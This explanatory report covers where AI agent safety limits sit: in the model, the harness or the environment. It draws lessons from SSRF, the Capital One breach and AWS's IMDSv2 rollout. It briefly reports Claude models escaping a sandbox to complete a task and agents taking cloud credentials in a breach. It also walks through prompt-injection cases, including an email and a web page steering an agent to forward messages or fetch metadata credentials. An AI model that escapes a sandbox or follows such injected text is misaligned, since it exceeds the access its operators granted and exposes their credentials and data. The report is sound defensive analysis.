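# Placing AI agent safety controls in the model, the harness, or the environment

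## What are the model, the harness and the environment, and what is SSRF?

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it finishes a task. Agents write and run code, manage files, read web pages and submit expense claims, often with the accounts and permissions of the person or company they work for. With this access, their mistakes can do a lot of damage, and attackers have a reason to target agents. The people who build and run agents can limit what an agent does in three places: the model that chooses the actions, the software that carries them out (the harness), and the machines, networks and accounts that the actions affect (the environment).

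Web security has faced a similar choice. In server-side request forgery, or SSRF, an outsider makes a trusted server send a request that the outsider could not send. Engineers have tried to stop these requests both in the code of individual applications and in the cloud services that run them, more urgently since the 2019 breach of Capital One, an American bank. An agent that fetches web pages can make the same kind of unwanted request, so the history of SSRF is some evidence about where to put limits on agents.

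### One action, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the working folder, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

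Suppose the user wants a diagram added to a project's README file. The model can only produce text, so it outputs a request for a tool, in this case a command that prints the file's contents. The harness reads the request and runs the command as a process on the user's computer. The operating system returns the contents only if that process has permission to read the file. The action fails if the model doesn't request the command, the harness doesn't run it, or the operating system denies access to the file. If the action involved a website or a database, a network rule or the remote service could block it at the last step instead.

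Whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions. Codex labels each item with a role, and some roles carry more weight than others, but the model still reads one sequence of text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text that reaches a model through its inputs steers it into actions its user or operator did not want. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox and finds an email with instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, which a vulnerable model might do.

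### Three layers and their borders

A model-level refusal is a limit that holds because the model's training or instructions lead it to decline an action. Anthropic trains its models to recognise typical injections. Other developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above text from third parties. These methods change how likely the model is to take an action. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when a developer trains a model never to do something, the likelihood that the rule holds depends on the input and its context.

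*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, defines the harness as the software around a model that manages everything except the model's reasoning. Tool calls pass through the harness, so it can check them before they run. Harness filtering may use fixed rules, permission prompts, a tool's own input checks or a second model's review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with a simple version that let it read files freely but required it to ask the user before writing to a file, running a shell command or using the network.

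The environment is every system the agent can reach, along with the limits those systems enforce. One such limit is a sandbox, an isolated place to run code with restricted access to files, the network and other systems. Another is egress control, which restricts the outside destinations a machine or program may contact, often through an allowlist that blocks everything not on it. A third is keeping credentials out of the agent's reach. A credential is a key or token that proves to a service who is asking and what they may do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* observes that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whoever or whatever prompts the attempt.

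Other sources draw these borders differently, and two Anthropic publications differ from each other. Anthropic's April 2026 paper lists the model, the harness, tools (email, a calendar, expense software) and the environment as separate layers. Its May 2026 engineering post lists the environment, the model and the external content that the agent can reach, and puts classifiers, which are models that label a text or an action as risky, under the model. The Frontier Model Forum separates the model, system guardrails, the harness and tools, and counts sandboxes as guardrails. Christodorescu and colleagues use model, system and user levels and put approval prompts at the user level.

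Anthropic groups classifiers with the model, which makes sense for identifying controls that can miss at random, since both can. The grouping is less useful for identifying who can install a control, because a company can put a classifier in front of a model it did not train. The rest of this report therefore counts a check on a tool call as harness filtering, even when a second model does the checking, and counts a limit that holds whatever the harness does as part of the environment. One test is whether the limit would still block an action if the harness approved everything.

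Some real designs combine harness and environment controls. Claude Code can run commands inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces, which is part of the environment, but a process in the harness, outside the sandbox, decides for each command whether to use it. The sandbox in Codex covers only Codex's own shell tool, according to Bolin. Tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the open Model Context Protocol, must provide their own guardrails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats tool gateways and egress proxies as parts of one enforcement mechanism, provided that together they check every security-relevant action before it runs. By the test above, the gateway would be part of the harness and the proxy part of the environment.

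### SSRF and the metadata service

MITRE's *CWE-918*, the entry for SSRF in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a web server that receives an address from elsewhere and retrieves its contents without making sure the request goes to the expected destination. Many ordinary features work roughly like this, such as a site that fetches a picture from an address the user types in. If the server accepts any address, the user can type one inside the company's own network. A firewall that would block the user lets the request through because it comes from the server.

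On a cloud machine one internal address is especially valuable. The metadata service tells software on the machine about its name, network and storage, and hands out temporary credentials for whatever role the owner has attached to the machine. Amazon had a good reason to build it. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that it spared customers from writing credentials into their software or distributing them to each machine. Outsiders cannot reach the service directly. Potentially any software on the machine can, however, and AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns customers not to keep passwords or long-lived keys in the data they supply to it. In the original design, being on the machine was all the proof of identity that the service required. A forged request passes that test, since it really does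 come from the machine. (The hardened version of November 2019, IMDSv2, requires a session token as well.)

Stolen credentials let a thief do whatever the role behind them permits. A thief can do far more harm with credentials for a role that can read every customer's records than with credentials for a role that can only write to one log file. Least privilege limits this harm by giving each account only the permissions its task needs. TechInformed reports that in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that agents with too many privileges can make a single compromise more damaging.

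Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because nobody knows the task until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but have no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Starting over with new permissions is safe, but the agent loses the context it has built up.

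### The confused deputy

SSRF is an example of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. His paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write there.

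Hardy could not trace the fault to any line of code. The output routine had been correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. The compiler held two authorities, the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was to replace the file name with a capability, an object that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

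MITRE's *CWE-441*, the parent entry of SSRF, lists three conditions that make a program that forwards requests vulnerable. The program has access that the requester lacks, the attacker cannot reach the target directly, and the attacker can craft a request that the program was not meant to forward. A server that fetches an internal address for a stranger meets all three.

A language model can be tricked into acting on instructions in a stranger's email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In SQL injection, an attacker types a command where a website expects data, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can't confuse them. A language model predicts the next token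 (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C suspects that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises assuming that an attacker who gets text into the prompt can use every tool the model can use, and relying on safeguards outside the model to constrain its actions.

The parallel between SSRF and prompt injection is good but loose. MITRE concedes that one could stretch "confused deputy" to cover most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker. A programmer can often list the destinations a server should contact, but an agent has to take some direction from what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues note that tool documentation must change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. Anthropic has also seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task,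 without anyone tricking them. A block on an internal address works the same way in all these cases, which is a large part of its appeal.

### A page that points inward

Suppose a company runs an agent on a cloud machine, and an employee asks it to summarise a public web page. The harness fetches the page and adds its text to the prompt. The text gives another address for the full article, but that address leads to the machine's metadata service. The model generates a call to fetch that address. If nothing blocks the request, the harness sends it, the service returns the machine's credentials, and the harness adds them to the prompt. A later tool call could then send them outside the company.

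The model could decline to request the fetch. To do that reliably, it would need to distinguish the page's instructions from the employee's and identify internal addresses. The prompt only loosely marks where an instruction came from, and the model may be unable to detect that an address is internal, since an ordinary-looking address can redirect to an internal one. Ignoring every link would not work either, because long articles often continue on another page. But the model does have the employee's request in its prompt, so it can recognize that a fetch has nothing to do with a summary.

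The harness could check the destination before sending a request. It would have to determine where the request ends up after any redirects and whether that address is internal, but it would not have to interpret the page. MITRE rates lists of forbidden addresses as only moderately effective, because attackers can often get round them, but says they may be the strongest option for a product that must be able to contact arbitrary sites. A browsing agent is such a product. For this task the harness could be stricter and allow only the site named in the employee's request, if its developers had built it to identify that site. It could also ask the employee, who would have to recognise an internal address on sight. Any of these checks covers only the calls that pass through it, and an agent with a shell tool could reach the same address another way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls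 the missing property complete mediation, meaning that no request can bypass the check.

In the environment, a firewall rule could block the fetching program from reaching the metadata service. The company could also run that program on a separate machine with no internal access, or switch the metadata service off, which AWS allows. These limits depend only on which program is calling and where it may go, not on the page, the employee or the model, and that makes them blunt. If other software on the machine gets its credentials from the metadata service, switching it off breaks that software, and a network rule that permits a public site permits harmful visits as well as useful ones. A narrow role would help even if every block failed, because the stolen credentials would give access to very little.

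### Cost, robustness and responsibility

The example shows the three measures on which the layers differ. One is cost, which here includes money, delay, engineering work and lost usefulness. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to follow links writes a worse summary of a two-page article. Anthropic compares its own products partly on cost. A full virtual machine has to boot before the agent's code can run. Claude Code's lighter sandbox starts quickly but relies on the user being able to read shell commands.

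Robustness is how well a limit holds when someone is trying to get around it or when another layer has already failed. Average success rates can be a misleading measure of robustness. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. A firewall rule produces the same result on every attempt, though that result will be consistently wrong if an administrator wrote the rule badly.

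Responsibility covers who can set a limit and who answers for its absence. The Frontier Model Forum divides it among model developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties whose services agents use, and users. In the page-summary case, the developer trains the model to refuse, the harness provider writes the destination check, the company chooses the machine's network and role, and the employee decides what to ask for and what to approve. The Forum does not list cloud providers separately, although the cloud provider chooses the metadata service's default settings.

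## What failed in the Capital One breach?

In March 2019 an outsider copied data on about 106 million people from storage that Capital One rented from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The outsider got in through a web application firewall, a program that inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. The firewall relayed the outsider's requests to AWS's metadata service, which returned credentials for the firewall's role. That role could list and read far more of the bank's storage than a firewall needs. Nobody at the bank noticed the copying. No AI was involved, but any one of several controls could have stopped or limited the theft, and the public record is detailed enough to consider each control separately.

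### From the first attempt to the disclosure

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), FBI agent Joel Martini describes what Capital One found in its logs. On 12 March somebody tried to reach the bank's data through a virtual private network, a service that hides a user's address. On 22 March somebody used the firewall's role to list the bank's storage several times and then copy data, including files of credit card applications. Some of these commands came through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic starts. On 21 April the intruder listed the storage again. A file on the code-sharing site GitHub had the same timestamp. It contained three commands (to get the credentials, list the storage and copy it) and the names of more than 700 storage folders, or "buckets".

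The file's web address included the full name of Paige Thompson, a Seattle engineer who had once worked on Amazon's storage service. According to *USA v. Thompson* (2025), a ruling on her sentence by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Thompson sent unsolicited messages about the theft to a security professional, Kat Valentine, in June 2019. Valentine reported it to Capital One, which received an email about the GitHub file on 17 July, 117 days after the copying began. The bank confirmed the intrusion on 19 July and announced it on 29 July, after the FBI had arrested Thompson. A jury convicted her of wire fraud and computer fraud in 2022.

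Capital One (2019) estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications made since 2005, which included names, addresses, dates of birth and incomes. The stolen data also included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. Capital One was still analysing the stolen files in January 2021, when it found about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers Thompson had taken.

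The complaint is vague about how the attacker got the credentials. Martini writes that a firewall misconfiguration let commands reach a server, but he doesn't mention SSRF or the metadata service. Those details come from the security news site Krebs on Security, which cited one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation. *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, a journal article by Neto, Madnick and colleagues, gives the same account but relies on the FBI, Krebs and a security company's blog, so it isn't independent confirmation. The account is still very likely right, because the stolen credentials belonged to the firewall's role, and software on an AWS machine normally gets such credentials from the metadata service.

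### The firewall

The firewall was ModSecurity, a free program that Capital One ran alongside its web server. Such a firewall has to accept requests from strangers and pass most of them on. The misconfiguration let Thompson send requests through the firewall to a destination it should never have contacted for her. If the firewall had relayed requests only to the websites it protected, she would have got no credentials from it, and this theft would not have happened.

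Once Capital One learned of the problem, it immediately corrected the setting, checked for other instances and added the issue to its automatic scans. But Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, pointed out that ModSecurity's default rules did not cover SSRF, as Krebs on Security reported. An administrator could install the firewall with its standard protections on and still be exposed to SSRF.

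A correct setting also protects only the server that has it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), Thompson built scanners to find AWS customers with misconfigured firewalls, and stole data from more than 30 organisations. She scanned millions of addresses, so even a rare mistake would have given her many targets. Scott Piper, an AWS security consultant, said in TechTarget's *Capital One hack highlights SSRF concerns for AWS* that Capital One had one of the most respected AWS security teams. If that team could misconfigure a firewall, it seems unwise to rely on every customer to avoid the same mistake.

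### The metadata service and the warnings about it

Even with the firewall misconfigured, Thompson could not have used it to collect the credentials if the metadata service had required something that a forged request lacked. Wiz, a cloud security company, judges that IMDSv2, which requires a session token, would have prevented this step. AWS released IMDSv2 less than four months after the bank announced the breach.

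A stricter metadata service could also have protected other customers with the same firewall problem, including those who didn't know they had it, although their firewalls might still have relayed requests to other internal systems. Either a correctly configured firewall or a stricter metadata service would have been enough to prevent the Capital One theft.

Piper told TechTarget that security specialists had discussed the weakness at conferences since 2014 and had repeatedly asked AWS to make the service stricter. Erik Peterson, then at the security company Veracode, described at the 2015 RSA Conference how SSRF could expose a cloud customer's credentials. He then recommended to members of the AWS team that the service require a special header, a labelled line of information sent with a web request, "but nothing ever happened." Google's cloud already required one.

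Michael Wardrop, a security engineer at Netflix, wrote on Twitter that the company had also asked AWS to follow Google and had not received a satisfactory response. He later deleted the tweet, so the evidence for the request is TechTarget's quotation. Netflix had built its own systems to detect and prevent the theft of AWS credentials, and its engineer William Bengston described them publicly in 2018. Capital One hired Bengston as its director of cloud security around June 2019, after Thompson had copied the data but before the bank knew.

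A required header helps because many SSRF flaws let an outsider choose the address of a request but not its headers. A header alone might not have prevented the Capital One breach, because a firewall that relays whole requests may relay their headers too, and public accounts do not make clear how much of each request Thompson controlled. Peterson and Johnson both favoured the header but accepted that it would have drawbacks. Peterson estimated that dozens or perhaps hundreds of interfaces that used the metadata service would stop working, whereas Piper thought the fix should be trivial for AWS. AWS denied that its service had caused the breach.

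### The role's permissions

Krebs on Security's source said that the firewall's role could list and read the files in any bucket. Martini gave a narrower account, in which the role could list more than 700 buckets but copy from only some of them. Either way, the role had far too much access. A firewall has no evident reason to read credit card applications, and Capital One told the FBI that this role did not ordinarily list buckets.

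Least privilege would have reduced the theft, possibly to nothing that mattered to customers, but it would not have prevented the intrusion. The stolen credentials would not have opened any of these files if the role had had no access to storage. Had the role needed one bucket, perhaps to save its own logs, Thompson could still have copied that bucket. Other permissions are worth limiting too, since Thompson used other AWS customers' credentials to start new servers and mine cryptocurrency at their expense.

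Thompson's other targets are a rough test of how much permissions matter. The Ninth Circuit found that she obtained credentials from at least 200 entities and stole data from at least 30, downloading it only "if the credentials permitted". She therefore seems to have stolen no data from most of the organisations whose credentials she took. Narrow roles probably explain some of these cases, but other organisations may have had little in storage, or she may not have tried to copy it.

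A former Capital One employee, who did not know the bank's current settings, described to TechTarget the usual pressures that could lead a well-regarded security team to give a firewall so much access. AWS permissions were so complex that the bank had a whole team for them. Engineers in a hurry granted more than the software needed, because setting permissions too narrowly would bring a flood of troubleshooting requests. Capital One had even built a tool, Cloud Custodian, to detect excessive permissions, and the former employee did not know why it had failed to prevent the breach. Narrow roles make extra work for engineers every week, while the benefit may not show for years, though it can be large. The bank expected the breach to cost it $100 million to $150 million in 2019 alone.

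### Encryption and monitoring

Capital One encrypted its data, but the same unauthorised access also allowed Thompson to decrypt it. The bank did not explain how. Most likely, the role had permission to use the decryption keys as well as to read the files, in which case encryption added no separate barrier.

Tokenization protected data better. The bank had replaced many Social Security and account numbers with generated stand-ins, and it used a different method and different keys to recover the originals. Thompson's access did not extend to those keys, and the tokenized data stayed protected. Capital One said over 99% of Social Security numbers were not compromised. The bank presumably had not tokenized the leaked numbers everywhere it stored them.

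The bank's monitoring failed even though its logs had captured the commands. After the tip, staff could match a log entry to the timestamp of the GitHub file. Neto and colleagues conclude that the bank lacked the controls to raise an alert when the commands ran or afterwards. In its *Consent Order* (2020), the OCC, which regulates US national banks, criticises how Capital One prevented data loss and handled alerts in its cloud systems. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings, which concern its cloud operations generally and not just this theft.

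The role whose credentials were stolen did not normally list buckets, so a simple rule could have caught it doing so several times from Tor addresses on 22 March. Peterson thought such a theft would be hard to spot because AWS logs are so verbose and stolen credentials look normal. That seems true of a role with varied work.

A fast response would have limited the loss more than detection alone. Neto and colleagues put the stolen data at nearly 30 gigabytes, which takes about 40 minutes to copy at 100 megabits per second. An alert that an analyst read the next morning might have revealed the breach four months sooner without saving much data. To prevent most of the loss, the bank would have needed to automatically suspend the role as soon as it listed the buckets, or to investigate the attempt of 12 March within ten days.

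The location of a monitor or block also matters. Thompson used the credentials directly against AWS's storage from outside, so the files did not have to pass through the firewall's machine. Egress control on that machine could have missed most of the theft. A commenter on the Krebs on Security article suggested configuring the storage itself to accept requests only from approved parts of the company's network. That would have blocked the copying as Thompson carried it out, even with valid credentials.

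### From firewalls to agents

Harness filtering is the closest match in an agent system to the firewall, because both check requests before passing them on. The metadata service, the role and the storage all belong to the environment. Nothing in the breach corresponds to the model, so it doesn't show how well model-level refusals work.

Capital One installed its firewall to keep attackers out, but the firewall read strangers' input and held a powerful role, which made it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. A harness check can end up in the same position if it reads hostile text and has its own credentials or network access. For example, a second model that reviews tool calls usually only needs to return a verdict, so giving it the agent's permissions would create another target unnecessarily.

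No part of the chain could assess the intent behind a request. The metadata service received a request from the right machine, and the storage service received valid credentials. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment describes Thompson's commands as implicitly posing as those of a user with permission to send them. A capable model in the firewall's place might have flagged that a stranger's web request was leading to a list of 700 buckets. But a firewall that could not contact the metadata service, or a role that could not read card applications, would have protected the data without any judgment of intent.

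The parallel between the firewall and an AI agent is weakest on permissions and monitoring. A firewall does the same job every day, so its owner can give it a narrow role and treat any departure from that role as suspicious. But someone might reasonably ask an agent to list 700 buckets and report which are out of date, and in that case listing them would not be a sign of theft.

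## What did hardening the metadata service change, and how long did it take?

IMDSv2, which AWS released in November 2019, stops most forged requests for credentials, including those that exploit undiscovered flaws. It does not stop code already running on the machine from getting credentials, including commands from any agent with a shell tool. Adoption was slow because AWS left the original version, IMDSv1, enabled alongside it. In 2025, about half of the machines in a large sample still accepted IMDSv1 requests.

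### A token before any credentials

Under IMDSv1, a program asks a fixed internal address for the role's credentials and receives them. Under IMDSv2, it must first open a session with a PUT request, which programs normally use to store data on a server, whereas a browser fetches a page with a GET request. The service replies with a secret token that the program must send as a header with every later request. A request without a valid token gets neither metadata nor credentials.

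A session can last up to six hours, and a program can open any number of sessions. The token works only on the machine where the session began, so someone who steals it cannot use it from another machine. The service keeps no copy of the token that a later request could retrieve. Software gets its own token, which AWS presented as a convenience because the owner doesn't have to distribute a password.

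The simplest relay that IMDSv2 has to block is a website feature that fetches any address a visitor types in. The visitor controls only the address. The website sends a GET request without a token, which IMDSv2 rejects, and the visitor can't use the website to get a token because that takes a PUT request.

When AWS analysed real vulnerabilities, it found many SSRF flaws that also let an attacker set headers. If the metadata service only required a fixed, publicly known header, the attacker could add it. Under IMDSv2 the attacker would still need to send a PUT request, and AWS concluded that the PUT request and the token together protect against the vast majority of SSRF flaws.

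A misconfigured web application firewall, such as Capital One's, is harder to block. Many of these firewalls pass on every header unchanged and add none of their own, so the website behind them needs no changes. An attacker's request with a fixed header would therefore get through. AWS examined third-party firewalls and their misconfigurations, and found that the vast majority do not let PUT requests through, since websites rarely need them.

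A reverse proxy, a server that receives requests on behalf of other servers, usually adds an X-Forwarded-For header that records the original caller's address. IMDSv2 does not issue a token to a request with this header, because the header means that the request started somewhere else. This blocks most open proxies, even if they accept PUT requests.

None of these checks would protect a machine misconfigured as an open router. A router forwards network packets without reading the web request inside, so an attacker can send a PUT request with any headers. AWS therefore limits how far the reply can travel. Every packet carries a counter. Each device that forwards the packet lowers the counter by one, and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. A typical packet starts at 64, but the packet with the token starts at 1 by default. A program on the machine can still receive the token, because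 the packet doesn't need to be forwarded. If the machine tries to forward the packet, the counter reaches zero and the machine discards it.

### The Google and Microsoft versions

Google and Microsoft require only a fixed header on requests to their metadata services, which does not block a relay that forwards its user's headers or lets the user set them. AWS calls its own combination "always strictly more effective" than a fixed header, and this seems right, judging by the design alone.

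But Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring software and publishes yearly figures on how its customers configure their systems, points out in *State of Cloud Security* (2024) that Google and Microsoft enforced their protection by default, while AWS customers had to switch off IMDSv1 themselves. Google and Microsoft's weaker design therefore gave more protection to customers who never changed a setting.

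Microsoft has since added a different kind of check, the Metadata Security Protocol. According to Redmond Dispatch's *Microsoft Rolls Out Metadata Security Protocol (MSP) to Enhance Security* (2025), a program inside the machine intercepts each metadata request, lets only authorised processes through and signs their requests. Jehudi (2025) writes in *Fortifying security for Ubuntu on Azure with Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* that the protocol is closed by default, unlike traditional metadata services, which are open by default to everything inside the machine. Jehudi lists sandbox escapes as well as SSRF among the problems it addresses.

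Microsoft explains the change partly by the spread of containers, which let several isolated programs share one machine. Treating the machine as the security boundary was reasonable when every program on it belonged to the same application, but it is less reasonable when one of those programs is an agent running code it has just written.

IMDSv2 checks the form of a request, whereas Microsoft's protocol checks which process sent it. The process check is closer to what an agent's owner needs, but it depends on the list of authorised processes. An authorised web application with an SSRF flaw could presumably still be made to request credentials. If a harness needs credentials for its own work, the owner has to write rules that allow the harness but not the commands it runs for the model. Microsoft claims only that the protocol eliminates some classes of attack and reduces others.

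### What IMDSv2 does not stop

An early objection to IMDSv2 was that some relays, such as firewalls and reverse proxies, forward every type of request, including PUT. An administrator can also configure one to add no X-Forwarded-For header. An outsider could use such a relay to get a token and then the credentials. The hop limit would not prevent this, because the relay receives the token on the machine itself and sends it out in a new packet.

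AWS claimed protection only in "the vast majority of cases" and published no figures from its analysis, so it is hard to say how common these relays are. Public accounts also don't establish whether Capital One's firewall would have passed a PUT request.

Code already running on a machine in EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, needs no relay because it can open a session and use the token as AWS intended. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that the Shai-Hulud family of malware, which spreads through hijacked software packages, targets the short-lived credentials in the metadata service as well as credentials in files.

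For agents, this second limit matters more than the first. If the agent in the earlier example, which summarises a web page and follows a link to the metadata service, can only send plain GET requests, IMDSv2 blocks the theft. If it also has a shell, it can send a PUT request and then use the token without exploiting any flaw, and the metadata service can't distinguish it from the software the credentials were meant for. OpenAI's agents took metadata credentials in July 2026 when they breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

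Running the agent in a container does not always keep it from getting credentials. Traffic from a container usually crosses a small virtual network inside the machine, which counts as a hop. Gibbs, in a practitioner's guide to the migration, notes that a hop limit of 1 therefore keeps containers from reaching the metadata service unless the owner allows them in. But the hop limit applies only to the reply that carries the token. IMDSv1 uses no token, so a container can still get credentials through it wherever the owner has left it on.

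The metadata service can give out powerful credentials. In 2024 Datadog examined clusters of machines running containers under Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. In 10% of the clusters, the machines had a role with dangerous permissions, such as full administrator access or access to all stored data. Datadog warned that, by default, an attacker who compromised a single group of containers could steal the credentials of the machine running it.

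IMDSv2 also does not protect credentials after a program has received them. The session token works only on one machine, but the credentials a program gets with it normally work from anywhere, as they did for Thompson. A customer can add a rule that makes them valid only from the machine that received them. AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* recommends this as an extra layer. Datadog found related rules, which accept requests only from trusted accounts or networks, in 55% of organisations in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, although most applied them to individual resources instead of across the whole organisation.

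### From option to default

When AWS launched IMDSv2, it called IMDSv1 "fully secure" and left both versions on by default. It only recommended that customers require IMDSv2. An attacker could still send the old kind of request to any machine that accepted it, so updating a program to use IMDSv2 did nothing for the machine's security until the owner turned IMDSv1 off. In 2023, AWS told customers that they would not get the full benefits of IMDSv2 until they did so.

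Few customers turned IMDSv1 off in the first years. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) found that 93% of EC2 machines did not require IMDSv2 in September 2022, almost three years after it launched. Of the organisations that used EC2, 95% had at least one such machine. Datadog blamed the lack of secure defaults.

AWS changed the defaults in stages. In late 2022 it let the makers of system images, the templates from which customers start machines, mark an image as requiring IMDSv2. Amazon Linux 2023, AWS's own operating system, was marked this way from March 2023. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) then announced that machines started through the quick-start menu in AWS's web console would accept only IMDSv2 from November 2023, and that newly released types of machine would do the same from mid-2024 unless the customer chose otherwise. The announcement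 repeated that both versions were fully secure.

In March 2024, AWS (2024) added a setting that makes IMDSv2 the default for all new machines in an account. The customer has to switch it on separately in each region where the account runs machines, or set a policy for the whole organisation. A stricter setting blocks the launch of any machine that would accept IMDSv1. Neither setting turns off IMDSv1 on existing machines.

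Datadog's figures rose over the same period. The share of EC2 machines that required IMDSv2 was 7% in 2022 and 21% in 2023 (Datadog, 2023), and 32% in September 2024. Datadog's other figure for 2024, 47%, is an average across organisations, which gives a company with ten machines the same weight as one with ten thousand. Because this average is higher than the overall share, organisations with many machines must have lagged behind those with few. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) gives the share for 2025 as one in two. That is Datadog's most recent figure, since its November 2026 edition has none for IMDSv2.

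These numbers come from Datadog's customers, who are not a random sample of AWS users. The 2022 sample covered just over 600 organisations and the later ones covered thousands, so the change in sample could explain part of the early rise. A rise from 7% to about half is too large for this to be the main cause.

Customers can still enable IMDSv1, the old version, according to AWS's documentation for Amazon Linux 2027, though a future version of Amazon Linux will probably not allow it. SUSE, which makes another version of Linux, made IMDSv2 the default in its new images, and its *Image Changes in AWS EC2 for IMDS Access* described IMDSv1 as on its way to extinction.

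### What the migration cost

In 2019, AWS added a second version of the metadata service instead of changing IMDSv1, which would have broken every program that relied on it. Existing programs kept working, but each customer had to find and update the ones that still used IMDSv1.

Datadog Security Labs' *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) divides the customer's work into four stages: finding the programs that still use IMDSv1, identifying their owners, updating the programs, and turning IMDSv1 off. Finding the programs is awkward because each tool has a limitation. One AWS metric identifies the machine that made an IMDSv1 request, but not the container. AWS's logs identify the role, which can be hard to trace to a machine. A third tool identifies the exact program, but takes considerable effort to install across a large company.

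Finding out who owns a machine can be harder still. If nobody has labelled it with the team responsible, an engineer may have to trace the software back to its source code and see who last changed it. The update is often small, such as replacing an old library. Gibbs calls the list of things that break "short and well-known", with old AWS libraries at the top, whereas Datadog Security Labs says the migration is a lot of work for large organisations. Both are probably right, since a fix that takes an hour on one machine can take months across thousands of machines whose owners are unknown.

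AWS's libraries also made old dependencies easy to miss. AWS's *IMDS credential provider* explains that some libraries try IMDSv2 first and fall back to IMDSv1 if they get certain errors, while newer ones have dropped IMDSv1. The fallback kept programs running, so an owner might not notice a failed IMDSv2 request until someone turned IMDSv1 off.

Customers could not fix other companies' products. The monitoring program Zabbix added a way to log in to AWS with a machine's role, but at first it worked only with IMDSv1, so anyone who relied on it had to leave IMDSv1 on. The developers added IMDSv2 support after a user requested it and cited AWS's mid-2024 change as a reason. In this small case, the default put pressure on a supplier as well as on customers.

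Many owners could have turned IMDSv1 off with little or no work. In September 2024, 70% of the machines in Datadog's sample had used only IMDSv2 in the previous two weeks, though only 32% required it. More than half of the machines that still accepted IMDSv1 therefore hadn't used it in those two weeks. The share that didn't need it may be somewhat lower, because AWS warns that most programs that use IMDSv1 do so when a machine starts or shuts down, and two weeks of logs from a long-running machine would miss that. Even so, much of the delay seems to have come less from software that needed IMDSv1 than from owners who didn't know the change was safe or hadn't got round to it.

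### Attacks on the machines left behind

Attackers were still looking for open machines more than five years after IMDSv2 came out. *Campaign Targets Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata via SSRF* (2025), by the network security company F5, describes a burst of requests between 13 and 25 March 2025 meant to make websites on EC2 fetch their own metadata, including credentials. The requests came from several addresses on one network. They varied in the same random pattern from every address, so F5 concluded that a single actor was responsible.

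F5's sensors recorded attempts, and F5 does not report any stolen credentials. The attempts were plain GET requests to IMDSv1. A machine that required IMDSv2 would have refused all of them, even if its website had an SSRF flaw. F5 recommends moving to IMDSv2, which it says "fully mitigates" the problem because SSRF flaws don't generally let an attacker set headers. That claim is too strong, given how many flaws AWS found that do let an attacker set them.

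In *IMDS Abused*, Wiz describes searching its customers' systems for programs that rarely contact the metadata service but had suddenly done so. One was Pandoc, a popular document converter, which an attacker was exploiting through a flaw that had not been publicly known. The attempt failed because the target required IMDSv2. No one could have written a patch or filter rule for that flaw in advance, but the metadata service rejected the request without any information about Pandoc, which is the main advantage of putting the limit in the environment.

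### An option and a default

After nearly three years as an option, IMDSv2 was required on 7% of machines. After about three more years, during which defaults changed, it was required on roughly half. Datadog credits greater awareness as well as the defaults, and the share had already tripled by the time AWS changed its console in November 2023. The age of the machines is better evidence that defaults mattered. In September 2024, 42% of machines less than two weeks old required IMDSv2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Awareness alone would not explain so large a gap, because an owner who knows about the problem can change an old machine too.

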